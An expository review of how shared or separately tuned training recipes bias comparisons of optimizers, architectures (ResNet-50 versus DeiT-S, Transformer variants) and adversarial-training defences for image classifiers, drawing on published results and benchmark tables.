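Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. A small batch gives a noisy gradient because it averages over little text, and MARS and AdEMAMix reduce this noise. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

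However, Semenov and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, reaching second place at 262,000 tokens per batch. A version of Muon did best in the shortest runs with the smallest batches. AdEMAMix did well with small batches, as the explanation predicts, but it also led with large ones.

Wen and colleagues also point to the learning rate, which seems a more likely cause. The best learning rates they found at 520 million parameters were between 0.004 and 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million. When Semenov and colleagues tried five learning rates on a smaller model, SOAP and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tested, while MARS did about equally well at all five. A higher learning rate might therefore have helped Muon and SOAP but made little difference to MARS.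 If so, the optimizers were tuned unequally even though they were tested at the same learning rates.

Another difference is that Wen and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate for the parameters that AdamW still updates in Muon runs, such as the embeddings. This probably matters less. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) varied that rate from half to 2.8 times its chosen value on models with 60 million parameters. The loss changed by at most 0.021, compared with Muon's lead over AdamW of 0.03 to 0.20.

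The name Muon can also cause confusion because it covers more than one version of the optimizer. The original version applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates. D-Muon does, and it performed much better in Semenov and colleagues' tests. It is also the fairer version to compare with the results of Wen and colleagues, who used weight decay too.

Semenov and colleagues attribute conflicting results in this field to researchers inheriting settings from popular software. They tested this with SOAP and AdamW on a model with 583 million parameters. After they raised the weight decay, lowered the final learning rate and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW outperformed SOAP, reversing the published order.

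### Muon's lead in larger models

Evidence is mixed on whether Muon's lead over AdamW shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that it does, and their fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Qiu and colleagues found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

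Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on the smallest model and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for the larger ones. When they kept these settings the same across model sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to the figure from Wen and colleagues.

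This suggests that Muon, rather than AdamW, may have been undertuned in Wen and colleagues' largest comparison. As the models grew, they readjusted Muon's learning rate but not its weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings against a full search only for AdamW. But the two studies used different data and batch sizes, so comparing them does not test this directly.

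Trying only a few settings may also hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's. Akhtar and colleagues tested 23 settings for each optimizer. A setting picked at random was on average 13.7% worse than the best one for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. With the best of ten random picks, these gaps shrank to 0.7% and 0.1%.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, again measured a speedup of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant raised Muon's speedup over AdamW to between 20% and 30%. The same rule also improves Adam, so that lead is not due to Muon alone.

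Evidence from much larger models also favours Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, Muon beat AdamW by 82.5% to 79.7% in mathematics and by 82.4% to 81.9% in common-sense reasoning, and tied with it in coding at 62.2%. The team did not tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer but set Muon's to make its updates about as large as AdamW's, which is unlikely to have favoured Muon. The smaller differences could be noise, but there is no sign here that Muon falls behind AdamW in larger models.

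## Why one shared recipe can still favour one side

In one of the optimizer studies, Muon and SOAP may have lost to MARS because all three ran at learning rates that happened to suit MARS. Comparisons of architectures can have the same problem, because a recipe shared by two networks may still suit one better than the other.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Wightman and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They worked hard to find the best recipe for each network, keeping to 300 epochs and the same batch size. Their best recipes were A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S. They then trained each network with both recipes.

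| | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Lead of DeiT-S, in points | −0.3 | +1.2 |

A researcher who trained both networks with A2 would conclude that ResNet-50 is better, and one who used T2 would conclude the opposite. The interaction is the difference between the two leads:

(80.4 − 79.2) − (79.6 − 79.9) = 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 points

When each network uses its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 80.4 − 79.9 = 0.5 points.

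These numbers are connected. Let p(A, T) be the accuracy that architecture A loses when it is trained with recipe T instead of its own best recipe T*(A):

p(A, T) = f(A, T*(A)) − f(A, T)

The lead under a shared recipe is then

f(A₂, T) − f(A₁, T) = [f(A₂, T*(A₂)) − f(A₁, T*(A₁))] − [p(A₂, T) − p(A₁, T)]

The first bracket is the lead when each architecture uses its own best recipe, and the second is the difference between their penalties for sharing one. Under A2, DeiT-S loses 0.8 points and ResNet-50 loses none, so DeiT-S's lead is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Under T2, ResNet-50 loses 0.7 points and DeiT-S loses none, so the lead is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The interaction of 1.5 is the sum of the two penalties. A shared recipe can be less than ideal for both networks and still rank them correctly. It reverses the ranking if the stronger network's penalty exceeds the weaker one's by more than the lead between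 the tuned networks.

Random variation between seeds can't explain the 1.5-point interaction. If all four scores vary as much as ResNet-50's did under A2, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.20 points, less than a seventh of its size. The evidence that ResNet-50 is ahead under A2 is much weaker, because its score came from a run that was 0.13 points above the average of 100 seeds. Using the average instead would cut its lead from 0.3 points to about 0.1.

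### A second test set

Wightman and colleagues also tested the four networks on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 photographs.

| | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Lead of DeiT-S, in points | +0.2 | +1.3 |

Here DeiT-S leads under both recipes, but its lead under A2 is too small to mean much because ResNet-50's score on this set varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The interaction, which is the difference between DeiT-S's leads under the two recipes, is 1.1 points. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 1.3 points.

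For ResNet-50, A2 beat T2 by 0.7 points on the usual photographs, but this advantage disappeared on the new ones. The team had chosen both recipes by their scores on the usual photographs, so some of the advantage may come from fitting those images. Its disappearance could also be noise, because the difference between two runs on ImageNet-V2 has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. For DeiT-S, T2's advantage was slightly larger on the new photographs than on the usual ones.

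### More recipes for the same pair

Researchers have also trained both networks with recipes other than A2 and T2. The A1, A2 and A3 recipes were designed for ResNet-50, and the one labelled DeiT comes from the paper that introduced DeiT-S.

| Shared recipe | Epochs | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Lead of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 100 | 78.1% | 73.8% | −4.3 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.9% | 79.6% | −0.3 |
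| A1 | 600 | 80.4% | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| T2 | 300 | 79.2% | 80.4% | +1.2 |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4% | 79.8% | +1.4 |

DeiT-S does worst with A3, the shortest recipe. A laboratory that adopted A3 to save computing time would conclude that ResNet-50 is far better. DeiT-S has its largest lead over ResNet-50 with the original DeiT recipe, although both networks perform better with T2.

The table also shows why the amount of tuning matters when each network has its own recipe. DeiT-S scores 79.8% with the original DeiT recipe and ResNet-50 scores 79.9% with A2, which is practically a tie. The half-point lead appeared only after Wightman and colleagues improved on the original DeiT recipe.

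Larger networks can lose even more accuracy from a recipe designed for ResNet-50. EfficientNetV2-rw-M, a convolutional network, scored 84.8% with a recipe that used much stronger augmentation and regularization, but only 80.6% with A1. Its lead over ResNet-50's 80.4% shrinks from 4.4 points to 0.2. It scored higher with the shorter recipes, 81.9% with A2 and 82.3% with A3, which suggests that it was overfitting during A1's longer training. Someone who saw only the A1 results could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the larger network's accuracy hardly justified its size.

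*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a work on architecture design, says that the lack of independent, exhaustive tuning of settings such as the learning rate is a serious obstacle to comparing architectures.

Sharing a recipe is probably safer when the architectures are closely related. *confopt* (2025), which presents software for neural architecture search, tested seven search methods in nine search spaces and trained each of the 63 resulting architectures with nine different hyperparameter settings. One setting was best for 53 of them, another for eight and a third for two. These counts don't show how much worse the other ten architectures would do with the first setting. The nine settings had also not been tuned beforehand, so the first may have been the only good one. Still, the result fits the idea that similar architectures usually need similar recipes, whereas a convolutional network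 and a transformer may need different ones.

### Why the same number can mean different things to two optimizers

The same effect appears in optimizers. Wen and colleagues found weight decay values of about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so two optimizers with the same weight decay λ but different learning rates η shrink them at different speeds.

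Apart from weight decay, Lion changes every weight by the full learning rate at each step, while AdamW usually changes it by less. Lion may therefore need a lower learning rate, and a higher λ to compensate. This is a plausible reason for the gap between 0.6 and 0.1, though there could be others.

Kron also needed an unusually high weight decay of about 0.5, which Wen and colleagues describe as crucial for it to beat AdamW. Using the conventional 0.1 for both would have given AdamW its best value and Kron a poor one. The learning rate can matter just as much. In their tests on a model with 520 million parameters, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value reduced its advantage over MARS, and changing a single setting was enough to reorder Muon, SOAP and MARS.

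### The case for fixed settings

Even so, some researchers prefer to keep the recipe fixed. Zhao and colleagues, who tested 19 changes to the Transformer with one recipe, say that tuning each change separately would bring back the confound they were trying to remove. If one method is tuned better than another, the difference in their scores partly reflects the tuning.

Their concern is justified, because the outcome of a search depends on which settings the researchers try and on luck. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reproduced parts of two earlier comparisons and reversed or erased the differences between optimizers just by searching over more settings. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) repeated the tuning of two optimizers, RMSProp and Adadelta, on eight problems with new random seeds. The repeated search sometimes chose different settings, and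 performance changed enough to alter rankings, a source of noise that a fixed recipe avoids.

Narang and colleagues, who ran the earlier study of Transformer changes, argue that a truly useful change should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", meaning that it works without much retuning. This makes sense for an engineer who already has a working recipe, because a change that helps immediately is more useful than one that helps only after a long search. The first kind is also more likely to keep working when the model or data changes.

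Their next argument is weaker. They say that if unsuitable settings were hiding good methods, at least a few methods should have happened to suit the shared settings, yet very few beat the baseline. But the settings came from T5, which is close to an ordinary Transformer, so they were not equally likely to suit every method. They probably hurt the baseline only slightly, and could easily have hurt the other methods more.

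Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that the changes that did help, such as QK-Norm and Softpick, helped under the shared recipe. But their study could only find changes that help under that recipe, so a change that needs a different learning rate would have been counted as a failure.

### Tuning the Universal Transformer

Narang and colleagues tested whether tuning could improve the Universal Transformer, which had done poorly in their comparison. This model applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a stack of different layers, and it has a mechanism that determines when to stop for each token. The researchers chose it because its inventors had claimed better results than the ordinary Transformer, and because it has many settings to adjust.

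With the shared settings, its loss after 65,536 training steps was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. The team then tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, some of the layer's internal functions, the width of the model and the learning rate schedule. Only two improved on 2.40, and the better of them reached 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer.

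Zhao and colleagues cite this test as evidence against separate tuning and say that 23 of the 25 attempts still underperformed. Those 23 failed to improve on the Universal Transformer's own starting point, but all 25 did worse than the ordinary Transformer. The original result is therefore less favourable to the Universal Transformer than they suggest.

However, the best configuration closed a large part of the gap:

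(2.40 − 2.265) / (2.40 − 2.182) = 0.135 / 0.218 = 62%

An improvement of 0.135 is large for this study. SwiGLU, one of the most successful small changes, lowered the loss by only 0.055 at the same stage of training. If tuning could improve other methods by even half as much as it improved the Universal Transformer, several of the reported failures might become successes.

The two successful configurations also changed the architecture, reducing the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger. Cutting the repetitions removed much of what made the design distinctive. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that a better learning rate schedule would have made the Universal Transformer succeed. But this is only one case, and the model had fewer than half the baseline's parameters and needed almost four times as much computation, so it may be a poor guide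 to methods that differ less from the ordinary Transformer.

Narang and colleagues also trained two other methods, Rezero and Fixup, with a different optimizer, but both still finished with a higher loss than the baseline.

### The case for separate tuning

Wen and colleagues call it unfair to transfer settings blindly from one optimizer to another. Their strongest evidence is that even optimizers with similar update rules can need very different settings. They consider a comparison fair if it uses the same kind of search to find each optimizer's settings, rather than giving every optimizer the same ones.

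Tuning brings the confound back if researchers try 100 settings for the new method and three for the baseline. Using the same search procedure for both removes that advantage, which answers part of the objection from Zhao and colleagues. The search can still favour one method, since a list of learning rates that suits it may leave out the best value for the other. If the best value found lies at the end of the list, researchers can detect this problem and extend the list, but they can't do so in a study with one fixed recipe.

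*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that most optimizers are only templates until someone supplies the settings or a method for choosing them. The search procedure, including the range of values it covers, should therefore count as part of the method under test. Muon with a fixed learning rate and Muon with a search over ten learning rates are then different methods, so AdamW can beat one and lose to the other without contradiction.

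*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) makes a related proposal to judge optimizers partly by how easily a search finds good settings for them. This gives some weight to engineers' preference for optimizers that need little tuning, without assuming that one set of settings is fair to all of them.

### Was the learning rate in the 2026 study too low?

The case for fixed settings is strongest if the shared recipe is a good one. Zhao and colleagues trained every 1.2-billion-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. For 520-million-parameter models, Wen and colleagues generally found that the best rates were 13 to 27 times higher, between 0.004 and 0.008.

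The two studies used different data and models, so this comparison can only suggest that the rate was too low. The higher range also covers several optimizers, not just the AdamW that Zhao and colleagues used. However, in one example with AdamW, Wen and colleagues settled on a rate of 0.008 for a model with 130 million parameters.

Wider models usually need lower learning rates, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model is twice as wide as one of these two models and four times as wide as the other. A common rule of thumb is to lower the rate in proportion to the width. Applying it to the two sets of results gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.004, which is still 7 to 13 times as high as 0.0003. Even the lower rates that Semenov and colleagues used were at least three times as high as 0.0003. Batch size is unlikely to explain the difference, because small batches are usually the ones that need low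 rates, and Zhao and colleagues used about a million tokens per update.

If a low learning rate lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same, and so do the rankings. But most of the gains in the study were around half a point, so fairly small differences in how much accuracy each model loses could create or hide them. QK-Norm may be an example. It normalizes the queries and keys, which limits extreme attention scores and should make high learning rates safer. Much of that benefit would not appear in a test at a low rate.

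The biggest failures are harder to explain by a poor learning rate, which would have to hurt sigmoid attention far more than the baseline to cause a gap of 16 points or more. Raising the rate might improve the baseline, but it would probably make HybridNorm, which broke down in the larger model, even less stable.

Training the baseline and the most promising changes at a few higher rates would show whether the low rate affected the smaller gains. Narang and colleagues' advice allows for such a test, since they recommend keeping settings fixed as far as possible, or at least measuring how well a change holds up when the settings vary.

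### Which question each comparison answers

The two sides are partly answering different questions. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S show how far the answers can differ.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Lead of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A2, the recipe for ResNet-50 | Should someone who uses ResNet-50 switch to DeiT-S without changing the recipe? | −0.3 |
| Both use T2, the recipe for DeiT-S | How much would someone who uses DeiT-S lose by switching to ResNet-50 without changing the recipe? | +1.2 |
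| Each uses its own best recipe | Which network is better for someone willing to tune either one? | +0.5 |

A paper that presents a new architecture as better in general usually makes the third kind of claim, which requires separate tuning. A study with one shared recipe, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, can support only a narrower claim about that recipe.

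## Adversarial training: gains that early stopping could match

Safety researchers face the same problem when they compare ways of protecting a model from attack. The best-documented case is adversarial training, a defence for image classifiers. Researchers published many improvements to it in 2018 and 2019, but in 2020 two teams found that adjusting ordinary training settings could produce equally large gains.

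### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the changes can be barely noticeable to a person. Researchers limit the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remaining share.

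Adversarial training alters the training images in the same way, so that the network learns from the attacks. It looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(w, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct category, L is the loss, and δ is a change within the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's choice of the most damaging change to each image. The outer minimum is the usual search for weights that reduce the loss, here on the altered images.

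No one can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random change and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and "clip" resets any value beyond the limit to the limit. A common choice is ten steps of 2/255. Each training step then takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Retraining a baseline therefore takes a lot of compute.

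Testing relies on the same approximation. If the attack misses a damaging change, the model looks more robust than it is. Many researchers therefore use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning and usually gives lower robustness scores than PGD alone.

### The cost of training too long

Aleksander Madry and colleagues introduced the PGD version of adversarial training in 2017, and it became the baseline for later methods. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained models with this method and tracked their robust test error throughout. On CIFAR-10, the error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on other datasets too.

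| Dataset | Limit on the change | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255 for the whole image | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 per colour value | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 62.7% | 85.5% |

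The second row uses a different kind of limit, which applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ImageNet row is less precise than the others because its error had a standard deviation of almost nine points across the last five epochs.

Ordinary training rarely overfits this badly, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. This put the baseline at a disadvantage against TRADES, a leading method from 2019 that adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack. A setting called β sets the penalty's weight. The original TRADES code stopped training one epoch after cutting the learning rate, close to where robust error is lowest. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for longer, it overfitted too.

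| Robust error on CIFAR-10 | Lowest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

TRADES leads the original method by 7.3 points if TRADES stops at its lowest error and the original method runs to the end. If both run to the end, TRADES leads by 0.8 points, and if both stop at their lowest error, the original method leads by 0.9. The two rows come from separate experiments that may have used slightly different attacks, so the differences of less than a point mean little.

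In a closer comparison, Rice and colleagues used the same network and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. With early stopping, the original adversarial training method had a robust error of 42.3%, against the published 43.4% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues' own version of the attack was slightly stronger and raised the errors to 43.2% and 45.0%, respectively.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (2020) concludes that early stopping can match the gains from virtually all then-recent improvements to adversarial training. The paper gives the most detail for TRADES, so the evidence is strongest for that method.

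They chose the stopping point using the test images, which could make the result look better than it should. To check this, they trained a smaller network and chose when to stop using 1,000 images set aside from the training data. The robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images, so the bias was small.

They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including Mixup and stronger penalties on large weights. The only one that did much better than early stopping alone was adding 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled. Combined with early stopping, this cut the error on the smaller network to 40.2%. The extra images are also part of the training recipe, so the study's biggest improvement did not come from a new training method either.

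### Twenty-one methods and their settings

Early stopping couldn't explain all the differences in results, because TRADES already used it. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) also noticed that the original method scored much higher in Rice and colleagues' tests than in Madry's paper, even without early stopping. They reviewed the papers and code for 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10 and found that the basic settings varied widely.

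| Setting | Values among the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.0001 in four, 0.0002 in nine, 0.0005 in eight |
| Epochs | 30 to 300 |
| Images per update | 32 to 256 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Early stopping of training | Two methods |

To see how much this mattered, they used the original method to train a WRN-34-10 with each of the three weight decay values. WRN-34-10 is a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels in each layer) with 34 layers and ten times the basic width.

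| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

The lowest weight decay reduces robust accuracy by more than seven points under PGD and almost six under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images changes by less than 0.3 points, so a researcher who tuned weight decay by that measure would have no reason to prefer 0.0005.

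Pang and colleagues used each model from its best point during training, so the robustness lost with low weight decay is separate from the loss that early stopping prevents. Networks with low weight decay learn faster at first but overfit sooner. They still ended up less robust when the team cut their learning rate earlier, before the overfitting began.

The team also compared the full settings used for TRADES with those used by Rice and colleagues, and found a difference of about five points of robust accuracy for the same method. The settings differ in weight decay (0.0002 and 0.0005), in how the attack starts, and in how one type of layer behaves while the software creates the attacks. Weight decay probably explains most of the difference, since it accounts for 4.5 points in the PGD column of the table.

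Differences of this size could easily reverse a ranking. At the time, the four best methods without extra data on AutoAttack's public leaderboard scored between 52.84% and 53.74%, a range of 0.9 points. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3.5 points under the same attack. If a new method and its baseline used different weight decay, a gain of a point or two is very little evidence that the new method is better.

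The same change in weight decay added only 1.1 and 1.4 points for two faster versions of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their findings may not hold on other datasets.

They also found a case where the choice of test attack hid most of a loss in robustness. One method uses weaker attacks early in training and strengthens them later. With one version of its schedule, a small network's accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, while its robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points under PGD and 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Attacks on language models can also vary in strength, so a defence tested only against a weak attack may look better than it is.

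### TRADES with a better recipe

TRADES was ahead each time Pang and colleagues trained both methods with the same weight decay. This is evidence that TRADES was an improvement, although Rice and colleagues' results could suggest that it never was. These are the AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10.

| Robust accuracy | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 48.72% | 52.19% |
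| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |
| Lead of TRADES, in points | +2.2 | +1.6 |

The original method with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues had made a similar comparison, using a weight decay of 0.0005 for the original method and 0.0002 for TRADES. Their study corrected the unfair advantage from early stopping but probably left one from weight decay, which favoured the original method.

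With the higher weight decay, TRADES has an accuracy of 84.0% on unaltered images, two points below the original method's 86.1%. Raising β generally increases robust accuracy and lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so part of TRADES's lead in robust accuracy may reflect the β its inventors chose.

With the higher weight decay, TRADES also moved to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods without extra data.

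| Method | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, retrained | WRN-34-20 | 86.43% | 54.39% |
| TRADES, retrained | WRN-34-10 | 85.49% | 53.94% |
| Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| Friendly adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| Original method, stopped early | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Local linearization | WRN-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |

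The second row is an average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points for robust accuracy. On the same network, TRADES therefore scores about four standard deviations higher than friendly adversarial training, a newer method. A poor recipe had made TRADES look worse than it was, and researchers who relied on its old score could have abandoned it too early.

The table doesn't show that TRADES is the best of these methods, though. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES but took the other methods' scores from the leaderboard, which tests released models. Friendly adversarial training and local linearization both used a weight decay of 0.0002, so they might improve with the higher value too.

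The size of the gain from retraining is also uncertain. Under a slightly stricter limit on the attacker (ε = 0.031), the original released TRADES model scored 53.08% and the retrained version averaged 54.28%, a gain of 1.2 points. But when Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with its original settings, they got only 51.85%, which would make the gain 2.4 points. A retrained baseline can be weaker than the released model, so it is worth testing both and reporting the better one.

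### Transformers and convolutional networks under attack

Researchers have also claimed that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, a claim about both architecture and safety. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer that had more than three times as many parameters and was trained with a different recipe. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Without adversarial training, both scored about 77% on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

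Adversarial training with the usual recipe worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% robust accuracy under a short PGD attack. The strong augmentation in DeiT-S's recipe, combined with the attacks, made the training images too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised DeiT-S's robust accuracy to about 44%. The next table uses a longer, 100-step attack.

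| Network | Activation function | Recipe | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | ResNet-50's | 66.8% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | ResNet-50's | 67.4% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | DeiT-S's, with gradual augmentation | 66.5% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | ResNet-50's | 59.9% | 31.9% |

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives its graph a sharp corner, and GELU is a smooth alternative. Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 removed DeiT-S's eight-point lead. The gap also closed under AutoAttack, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, compared with 35.50% for DeiT-S.

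Bai and colleagues describe this as giving ResNet-50 the transformer's training recipe, but the activation function is part of the architecture. The parts of the recipe they tried to transfer did not help. ResNet-50's training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimizer and became unstable with its augmentation, and DeiT-S lost more than eight points with ResNet-50's recipe. The experiment shows that attention isn't needed to reach DeiT-S's robustness, but it doesn't show that the earlier lead came from training.

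The benefit of GELU may also depend on the setting. When Pang and colleagues tried it in a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 53.6% to 52.2%. Softplus, another smooth function, raised robust accuracy slightly.

The recipe does seem to explain the gap for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker covers up to a tenth of the image with four textured patches. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of these images correctly and DeiT-S 47.7%. ResNet-50's score rose to 48.6% when it was trained with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, as DeiT-S had been. It reached 49.1% with CutMix alone, perhaps because CutMix also pastes patches onto images.

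Bai and colleagues then tested the networks on unusual images that no attacker had altered. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that are hard to classify, ImageNet-C contains images with faults such as blur and noise, and Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes in an image but removes the original textures. The researchers tried several optimizers, schedules and augmentations for ResNet-50 and kept the best combination.

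| | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

The team says that training settings have only subtle effects here, but the better recipe closed about a third of the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. DeiT-S still had a clear lead on all three, even though the team had used these same tests to choose ResNet-50's recipe. The transformer's advantage here is therefore more convincing than its advantage under adversarial attack.

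More recently, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim for transformers' adversarial robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they report a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10, 3.9 points above the previous best they list. Their results show how much of this gain came from longer training. All these models were trained with TRADES and millions of images from an image generator.

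| Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (WideResNet) | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 (transformer) | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 (larger transformer) | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 74.97% |

ViT-L/2 has about as many parameters as WRN-70-16 and leads it by 1.5 points after 2,000 epochs. The other 2.8 points of its lead came from training it five times as long. ViT-B/2 leads by only 0.6 points at 2,000 epochs, but it has a third of the parameters and needs little more than half the computation per image, so it is still efficient.

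Wu and colleagues tuned the recipe for transformers, replacing the usual SGD optimizer with Lion and lowering β from 5 to 3. This was reasonable, since their transformer reached only 75% with SGD even on unaltered images. They also tried Lion on a smaller WideResNet, where it added only 0.1 points, but they did not give a WideResNet the transformer's longer training. Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached about 74% robust accuracy with a WideResNet, using more training compute and 300 million synthetic images, so the transformer leads by roughly one point.

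### Robustness benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, which grew out of the earlier AutoAttack rankings, is the main leaderboard for this field. *RobustBench* (2020) presents it as a way to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models. Testing every model with AutoAttack solves much of the measurement problem, and the organizers invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated a defence's robustness. But the models still differ in their data, training lengths and settings, so a higher rank doesn't show that a training method is better.

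RobustBench remains the usual reference, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. However, RobustBench has not kept up with new models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on its main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, more than 20 points above the retrained TRADES model of 2020. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the best score was 62.12%.

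Much of the progress in robustness on CIFAR-10 probably came from data. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% with 90% synthetic images. Robust overfitting may explain some of this 17-point difference, because Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images. In 2023, a redesigned WideResNet had improved the record by only 0.4 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%.

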